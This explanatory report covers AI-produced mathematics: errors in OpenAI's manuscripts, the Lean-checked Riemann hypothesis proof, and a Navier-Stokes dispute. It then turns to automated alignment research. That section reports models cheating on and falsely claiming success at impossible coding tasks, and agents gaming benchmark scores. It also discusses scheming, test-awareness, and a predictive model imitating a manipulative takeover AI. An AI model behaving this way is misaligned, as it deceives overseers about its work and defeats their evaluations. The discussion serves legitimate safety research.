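Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with stronger models for research papers. They ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints, which Liu identifies as part of the October release. One is about four-dimensional Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment in every direction. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. OpenAI's own models had missed them. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision.

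The 11 papers were not a random sample of the release. Each claimed to solve a central problem, and OpenAI may have checked its most prominent results more carefully than the rest. If the 11 had been picked at random, we could be 95% confident that at least three-quarters of all the manuscripts contained a mistake of this kind. None of the 11 had a false main conclusion, but even with a random sample we could only be equally confident that the share with one was no more than about 24%.

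Liu describes two other cases in which OSVerify found an error that ordinary reviews by models had missed. In one, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed a draft proof about a number called the Manin constant and found nothing wrong in 12 rounds in total. OSVerify then found an error using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. If each review had independently had an even chance of finding the error, all 12 would have missed it only once in about 4,000 cases. Either the chance was much lower or the models tended to miss the same errors, so their 12 approvals were weak evidence that the draft was right.

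The second case involved a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and another OpenAI system, Codex, reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated it.

Liu is an author of the OSVerify paper and of the draft about the Manin constant, so his account is not an independent test. The team also chose which cases to describe, and an error that OSVerify missed would be less likely to be noticed. The cases show that ordinary model reviews can miss real errors, but they don't establish a false acceptance rate for the stronger version of OSVerify.

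A model can also be too quick to reject a result. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results in OpenAI's release. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. That answer is weak evidence against the proof, because a model may reject a surprising claim without finding an error in it.

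### The time it takes to read the manuscripts

Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper or proof. At that rate it could check the 719 remaining manuscripts in 700 to 3,600 hours, and many copies could run at once. People would then have to confirm the errors it reported and look for ones it had missed. A specialist who needed 20 hours for each manuscript would take about eight years of full-time work to read them all once.

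Even finding the relevant manuscripts takes time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 connected with his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI's guide, which summarizes each result, is about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming.

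The quality of the writing varies. Bauerschmidt called some of the texts AI slop. One of Lee's senior colleagues could not understand the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting, and said he would have rejected it immediately if a journal had asked him to referee it. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, said the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other authors. OpenAI had a person edit the manuscript on the zeta function to make it more readable.

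Unclear writing makes errors harder to find, since a reader who can't follow a step can't tell whether it is wrong. Liu describes this problem in papers by the proof-writing systems he works on, which compress too many steps and use unusual notation. Even a correct proof gives mathematicians little to build on if nobody can read it.

These manuscripts arrived when mathematicians already had more AI-assisted work to read. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Some of this rise may be because authors became more willing to disclose AI use. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

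### Arguments about how OpenAI published the manuscripts

Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said that the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. OpenAI argues that the results will help the field advance, and it has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where researchers can study them. Publication also lets outsiders look for errors. The repository keeps earlier versions of each manuscript, so readers can see what OpenAI corrected.

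Many critics object to the way OpenAI published the manuscripts more than to the mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, though he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

Nie and colleagues cite a warning by the mathematician Henry Cohn that people who produce AI solutions without verifying them can shift a lot of work onto other researchers. The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September 2026, said that publishing over 700 files at once was a demonstration of power, not scholarship. It asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

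OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) summarises the group's recommendations of 29 September. The group asked companies to publish important results with references, information about how they obtained them and, where possible, formal proofs. OpenAI followed some of this advice. But the group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and OpenAI's model was still unavailable when the company published the manuscripts. Outsiders could check the proofs but could not rerun the model to see how often it solved the same problems.

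Townsend thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Readers could then have started with results whose steps a computer had already checked. But this would have delayed about 216 main results, including any that are correct and useful now, until they had formal proofs.

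## The Riemann hypothesis proof: what a formal check establishes

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. Unlike OpenAI's manuscripts, the proof came without a prose version. No person could read that much code, so mathematicians had to rely on computer checks.

### The hypothesis and the release

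A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, and the Riemann zeta function turns one complex number into another. The Riemann hypothesis is that every number the function turns into zero, except the negative even numbers, has a real part of 1/2.

These zeros determine how far the count of primes can differ from the usual estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 in this case. Computers have confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but infinitely many remain unchecked.

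Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean archive. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive. The archive proves the hypothesis and also a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Alpöge also wrote that a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, a claim that has no bearing on the code. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that this had been a joke and apologised.

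### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov needed to show that such a curve can't have too many points. The basic idea works for ordinary polynomials too. A polynomial vanishes to order 3 at x = 5 if it is divisible by (x − 5)³. If a nonzero polynomial of degree D vanishes to order m at each of N points, then

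m · N ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

If a polynomial of degree 100 vanishes to order 10 at every point in question, there are at most ten such points. The difficult part is finding a polynomial with a low degree and a high order of vanishing.

Divisibility by a high power can play the role for whole numbers that vanishing to a high order plays for functions. A whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size, so proving that it is smaller proves that it is zero. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained the new proof in 15 steps, and one of its central ideas is such a conflict between high divisibility and limited size.

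Alpöge built the objects he needed with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Reports differ on who thought of the chain. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* attributes the chain to Alpöge and only its length to Claude. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise mentions only Claude's suggestion that the length should be the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

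According to all the reports, Alpöge chose the general direction and Claude was ahead of him by the end. He wrote that it had by then "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

### How Lean works

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, uses this definition of an odd number as an example:

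```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
```

In words, a natural number n is odd if there is a natural number k such that n = 2k + 1. With that definition, a theorem and its proof can fit on one line:

```
theorem seven_is_odd : odd 7 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The theorem's name comes first, then its statement after the colon, and its proof after the ":=" sign. The proof supplies 3 for k, and "rfl" makes Lean calculate both sides of 7 = 2 · 3 + 1 and check that they are equal. If the proof used 2 instead, the right-hand side would be 5 and Lean would reject the proof.

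De Moura's next example covers infinitely many cases by proving that the square of any odd number is odd, because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. People writing longer proofs rarely write every step by hand. They use programs called tactics to fill in the details. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules of logic, so it should reject a proof that contains a mistake by the author, a language model or a tactic.

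The kernel has no way of checking whether a definition matches what people mean by a word. If the definition of odd had said 2 * k by mistake, Lean would accept a proof that 8 is odd. Other mismatches are harder to notice. Lean accepts the following theorem:

```
theorem strange : 3 - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

Lean can prove that 3 − 5 = 0. By default, it treats 3 and 5 as natural numbers, which do not include −2, so its subtraction stops at zero. The proof is valid, but someone who reads the minus sign in the ordinary way will misunderstand what it proves. The problem of statement fidelity is whether the formally proved statement is the one people meant.

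### The four criteria

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof on 21 November using four criteria, each of which rules out a different way a formal proof can be misleading.

They first confirmed that the statement was right. Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean users maintain together, already contained the Riemann hypothesis as an unproved statement. With slightly simplified notation, it reads:

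```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

For every complex number s where the zeta function is zero, if s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns a value there.

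This criterion rules out a correct proof of the wrong theorem. If the statement had also required the real part of s to be greater than 1, the theorem would be easy to prove, because the zeta function has no zeros in that region, but it would have nothing to do with the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's statement in a specialist journal 16 months before Alpöge's release, so the statement could not have been written to suit his argument.

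The second criterion is that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process every file without an error. An archive fails if files are missing or Lean rejects a step. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises authors to publish their code as a project that records the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, so that others can compile it too. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's archive, and all obtained the same exported proof. The job took 21 hours on a powerful rented computer, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

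Code that compiles could still prove the wrong statement, because an author could redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that the last theorem only looked like the Riemann hypothesis. The third criterion is therefore that the code proves the correct statement. To check this, the checkers stated the hypothesis in a separate file using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to that statement.

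Finally, the proof has to be valid, and passing Lean's check might not guarantee this. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug, since fixed, that let Lean mark a bogus short proof of a famous theorem as checked. Kernels written by different people in different programming languages are less likely to share a bug, so the communities ran several on the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The export is a plain record of proof steps, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files couldn't run and interfere with the checks.

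Agreement among several kernels is much better evidence than agreement among several language models, because each kernel applies exact rules to every step. Kernels could still share a mistake in those rules, which is why the formal proofs about con-leche and con-ron are useful.

### Andrew Sutherland's checks

Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had asked OpenAI to publish its model's failures, kept a public record of further checks. Maier describes where they stood on the morning of 22 November. The Mathlib files in the archive were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not assumed anything he was supposed to prove. A search found no use of "sorry", the keyword that makes Lean temporarily accept a missing proof. A second compilation, isolated from the internet and the rest of the computer,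 produced an exported proof identical to the first.

Another check derived a known consequence from the new theorem. Robin's inequality states that for every whole number n above 5,040,

sum of the divisors of n < e^γ · n · ln(ln n),

where γ is about 0.577. For 5,040 itself the sum is 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237, so the inequality fails. For 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 on the left and about 39,878 on the right. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality is true for all larger n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Volunteers joined an existing formal proof of that link to Alpöge's theorem and obtained Robin's inequality, which uses only elementary terms. This is good evidence that the formal statement of the hypothesis has its usual meaning, because a faulty version would probably not imply the inequality.

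Lean's checker had accepted every file, but some runs were unfinished, including the official kernel's check of the full exported proof. This seems to conflict with the communities' statement of the previous day, which lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. The discrepancy has little effect on the conclusion, since four other kernels had accepted the same export. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was approximately zero.

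### Shorter versions and first explanations

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter Lean proofs of the same theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. An ordinary computer can compile the new code in one or two hours. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors. Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

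Outside volunteers had already tried to shorten the original. ITHome reports that deleting everything the final theorems did not use would have removed at most 8% of it. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest developed the theories it relies on. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long chain of reasoning, simplified it across file boundaries, and condensed it again. They also replaced some parts with new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, and no mathematician had read all of it when the team released it.

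Several people are trying to rewrite the proof as ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein's written account reached 265 pages on 22 November and still has several intermediate results to explain. Two other expositions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, according to Root.cz. AI did much of the work on both, and no one has fully reviewed either. They are informal, so they can contain the kinds of error readers found in OpenAI's manuscripts, even though the theorem they explain is true.

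On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its formal proof relies on three additional axioms, which are meant to state theorems from published papers. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so someone still has to confirm that they match those theorems. By 1 December nobody had reported a substantiated error that would refute Alpöge's own proof.

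### OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations

Two months earlier, there was a dispute over the statement of a theorem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can break down. A large group of AI agents produced it in 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

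OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates how long the formal check would have taken without AI. A rule of thumb for undergraduate textbooks is 40 hours per page. If research takes 20 times as long, the paper would need 40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI reported 17. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are a computer system's running time, not a person's working hours. But if checking the steps now takes so little time, deciding whether the statement is right becomes a larger share of the work that people have to do.

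OpenAI's theorem concerns the forced equations, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The prize problem as written allows such a force, so Scientific American considered the problem solved in that form. But many experts think of the problem without a force, and the method may not extend to that case.

Liu reports a separate dispute over whether the formal statement captures the theorem in the paper. A simplified example shows how such a statement could go wrong. Let v be the speed of an object that starts at rest, and let the force on it make v grow at the rate 1/(1 − t)² at time t. Then

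v = 1/(1 − t) − 1,

which becomes infinite at t = 1. There is nothing surprising here, because the force itself becomes infinite at that moment. A theorem about breakdown is interesting only if the force stays smooth throughout. If a formal statement left out that condition, a model could prove it almost at once and Lean would accept the proof. This is an invented case, not the critics' actual objection, but a statement about fluids needs many such conditions, on the force, the starting flow and the meaning of breakdown. Experts had to examine OpenAI's version after the announcement, while the Riemann statement had been public for more than a year before anyone proved it.

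Mathematicians also argued about credit. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working in a personal capacity, had announced a breakdown in the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluids. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He said the model had solved the Euler problem by a quite different method, and that OpenAI had not given its models the pair's prompts or proofs. He accepted that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI developed that proof over the weekend after, according to Buckmaster, news of the pair's progress had reached the company.

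Buckmaster also says that Bubeck would not tell him whether the training data included users' conversations, which might have contained the pair's own prompts. If those prompts were included, the model could have learned part of the method from people who were solving a closely related problem. Neither Buckmaster's allegation nor Bubeck's denial settles whether this happened. Bubeck's reply concerns where the proof came from, so it doesn't address the criticism of the formal statement.

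The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that the problem may have been resolved. In early December researchers still had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report summarised in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown without a force, including about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu wrote that nobody had yet independently checked the proof and that the pair had not released its numerical part.

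### Evidence about what models can do

The Riemann proof refutes the mathematician Alain Connes's statement in 2000 that the Millennium Prize Problems were "totally inaccessible to computers". It also refutes the broader claim that systems built on imitation can't help to solve famous open problems. It doesn't show that imitation alone would have been enough, because Claude's training also includes reinforcement learning and Alpöge used an unreleased version.

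Anthropic had reported in August that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked and produced a lesser result instead. The company has not said how many other attempts it made or what they cost, so the success rate is unknown.

It is also unclear how well Claude would have done alone. Alpöge is a number theorist who had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and he chose which approaches to pursue. To separate his contribution from the model's, someone would have to run the same model without him or with a less expert partner. Claude has relied less on a mathematician's ideas in other work. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But people had proved that theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had a human argument to follow.

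It will take longer to judge whether the Riemann proof contains new ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier, weaker result about the zeta function, but at first glance thought the new proof was completely different. Stepanov's method is more than fifty years old, but applying it to whole numbers could count as a new connection between known subjects.

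Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's release, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, the hypothesis already had an unpublished human solution.

### A correct proof that nobody understands

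Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding the proof, because those theorems depend only on the hypothesis being true. The same applies to results that assume the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. Other results assume the hypothesis for broader families of functions, which Alpöge's theorems don't cover.

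People who want to extend the method themselves need to know why it works. Terence Tao said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, and compared it to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, goes further. She doesn't consider the proof mathematics at all, and likens it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter. Her objection is about the purpose of mathematics, so checking the code again couldn't answer it. Tao's complaint may become less true as the explanations improve. He was speaking within weeks of the release, and Rubinstein's 15 steps already give specialists something to study.

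The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Those rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). No journal had published a complete account by early December 2026, so the institute can't consider an award before December 2028.

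## Research on AI alignment: no solved examples and no proof checker

Alpöge and Claude had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and programs could check every step of the Lean proof that Alpöge released. Research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, often has neither an exact problem statement nor a program that can check the answer. Although *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", nobody knows how to align systems more capable than people. The training text therefore contains no solution to imitate, and no program can verify a proposed one.

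Some researchers hope that models will do much of this work. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) describes an OpenAI team's plan to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. The team would first build a trustworthy AI researcher with roughly human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

### Asking a model for future research

The simplest way to get such a researcher is to have a text predictor imitate one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considers this the best of the simple proposals, because a faithful imitation of today's researchers should do at least as well as they would and could work faster. But he argues that it helps mainly when people are already close to a solution. His argument concerns models that only predict text, without reinforcement learning.

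Suppose someone gives such a model the heading of a post by Wentworth dated 2050, and the model continues with the text it predicts would follow. The user wants ideas that nobody has had yet, so the model has to predict writing very different from its training data. If it can't, it will only produce variations on existing ideas. A model that predicts the future very well could be worse. If it predicts that AI will take over before 2050, its most likely continuation may be what that AI would write under Wentworth's name, possibly to manipulate the reader.

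The user wants the work of researchers who have spent decades in a safe, stable environment. A detailed simulation could place researchers in such an environment, but a prompt can't, because it only selects among texts that the model predicts could occur in our world. A good predictor would classify even a description of a safer world as something made up by a person in this one. Researchers have had some success in changing a model's assumptions by editing its internals, but Wentworth doubts that they can yet do this for anything as complicated as a world without an AI takeover.

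He measures the help people need in bits. Each bit doubles the chance of success, so if the chance without help is p,

bits needed = log₂(1/p).

If the chance is 1 in 32, five doublings make success certain, so people need 5 bits. If it is one in a million, they need about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The relevant chance is the model's own estimate, because that determines what it predicts.

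When the model assigns a very low probability to researchers solving alignment in time, ruling out a takeover doesn't help much either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this probability is one in a million, and that the model assigns nine in a million to a nuclear war or an asteroid stopping AI development first. Conditioned on no takeover, the model will assign a 90% probability to a catastrophe, and few of the futures it predicts will contain useful research. Wentworth's measure gives the amount of help people need, and he argues that imitation can supply only a limited amount, but he doesn't estimate that limit.

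*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, makes the related argument that asking for more from the predicted researcher means conditioning on something less likely, which raises the risk that the model instead predicts what a dangerous AI would write. By the same arithmetic, most of the proofs a referee accepts can be wrong if few of the submissions were right.

Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability that a dangerous AI wrote a post and a 99% probability that a human did. If both are equally likely to write an ordinary post, the probability that the AI wrote it stays at 1% when the post is ordinary. But if the AI would write a breakthrough half the time and the human only once in a thousand, the probability rises to 83% when the post is a breakthrough.

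According to the paper, conditioning on a good outcome can still work much better than just hoping for one if the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing.

### Replies to Wentworth

Several people who discussed Wentworth's argument suggested asking less of the model. It could imitate thousands of today's researchers at once, criticise its own ideas and pass the best ones to people. Another proposal was to restart the imitated researcher at the same date each session, with written notes from all earlier sessions. The model would then never have to predict the distant future, and its users could occasionally compare its predictions with what the real researcher does. These proposals reduce the risk of imitating a future AI, but someone still has to recognise a good idea.

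One commenter pointed out that the training text contains plenty of fiction set in other worlds. Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote all of it. A novelist can describe a researcher in a safer world but doesn't know what that researcher would discover.

Another objection is that more bits don't always mean more difficulty. A model can easily imagine any particular sequence of ten rainy or sunny days, even though its probability is only about one in a thousand, or 10 bits. A user might therefore choose a series of ordinary events that makes a takeover less likely, such as weather that affects voter turnout and leads to strict regulation of AI. The commenter who proposed this admitted that the model might instead infer from such an odd pattern that an AI was controlling the weather.

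Wentworth would still use the method if models reached human-level intelligence next month and nobody could delay their release. He would ask for research from the near future and read it before asking for research from later dates.

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond human examples, as it did in Go, but it needs a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Researchers disagree about whether people can judge alignment research well enough to provide one.

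### Whether research is easier to judge than to produce

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued for automated alignment research on the grounds that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play, and customers can compare phones they could not build. If the same is true of alignment research, models can produce most of it while people concentrate on judging it.

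One of his examples is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet in experiments where two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that peer review is unreliable, because a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

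Both descriptions fit the same numbers. Suppose each committee accepts 23 of 100 papers, and about half of those are the same papers. The committees then disagree on about 23 papers and agree on 77. If each had accepted 23 papers at random, they would agree on about 65, because both would reject most papers. The reviews therefore contain some information, though less than 77% agreement suggests. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since reviewers can make the same mistake.

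Leike accepted that his examples don't prove the point for alignment. He also named cases where judging is harder, such as finding a flaw that a malicious model has hidden in code too dangerous to run. But he argued that if people can't judge alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it. This is a good reason to improve evaluation methods, but it doesn't show that current ones are adequate.

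Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that the answer depends on the kind of research:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | By whether a measurement improves | Much work on making AI more capable |
| Normal science | By experiments, predictions and proofs | Physics, biology, mathematics and much alignment research |
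| Conceptual research | Mainly by thinking about it | Philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some alignment research |

People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual research. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest. He thinks the plan has a real chance of working but could fail for several reasons, including a shortage of data. Alignment is a young field, so a model has few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to correct it.

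A commenter replying to Carlsmith under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, on the web forum LessWrong, is less hopeful and argues that capabilities research may always be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue or by the production of chips and electricity, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on fallible human judgment, and some failures may be permanent.

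### Plausible work with undetected errors

According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Wentworth has since argued that disaster is most likely to come from "AI slop", meaning work that looks good but doesn't solve the problem, rather than from AI that deliberately schemes against people.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop a similar argument in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgment is systematically wrong about them. One example is deciding what a laboratory test shows about how an AI will behave when it could do serious harm, since nobody can safely test that directly.

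If developers train a model to win human approval on these tasks, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones people overlook. The model may also make errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the AI under test that it is being tested.

Current models misreport their work on impossible tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These false claims are fairly easy to catch because the programs don't work, but a false claim about a conceptual question may leave no such evidence.

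Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% at first, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which still has a 10% chance of being false, and that they tell us nothing if it is. The chance of scheming is then about

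0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%,

or roughly 50 times as high.

In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists abandoned the ether, a substance they had thought carried light, after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers can't rely on this process if the correction comes only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* worries about a different kind of error, where researchers frame the problem wrongly. Aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers had been checking the automation against its specification, and it took researchers from outside engineering to see that pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing. An automated researcher could likewise give a correct answer to the wrong question.

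One proposed remedy is to split a difficult judgment into easier ones, for example by having two models debate and a person decide a single disputed point. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment. Existing methods also don't provide a way to combine answers whose errors are related.

### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

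Some alignment problems are easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports tests on ten of them, including deception, flattery and the invention of false claims, carried out in a research programme run by Anthropic. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small open model, and received scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

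A benchmark's score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so they had to improve on every benchmark.

For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations where another model tried to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

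Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from made little difference to their results.

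The agents had much earlier work to imitate. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% followed one published approach, and of those for reducing power-seeking, 95% used standard training on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers removed the initial literature review in a test on flattery, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once. These problems are therefore more like new examples of a familiar problem than open problems with no known method.

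The training may also have had harmful side effects that the study could not measure well. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but the test of following instructions had so few questions that they could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent just reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

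A separate test was closer to the plan of having one generation of models align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a somewhat more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its data, so the score may overstate the improvement.

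These results are good evidence that models can improve scores on the measures alignment researchers already use. They are much weaker evidence that models can make progress on questions with no agreed measure, because the agents succeeded by trying many methods and keeping those that scored best. The quality of the measure also mattered, since improvements made using only one benchmark did not carry over to other tests.

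### Two research questions without a benchmark

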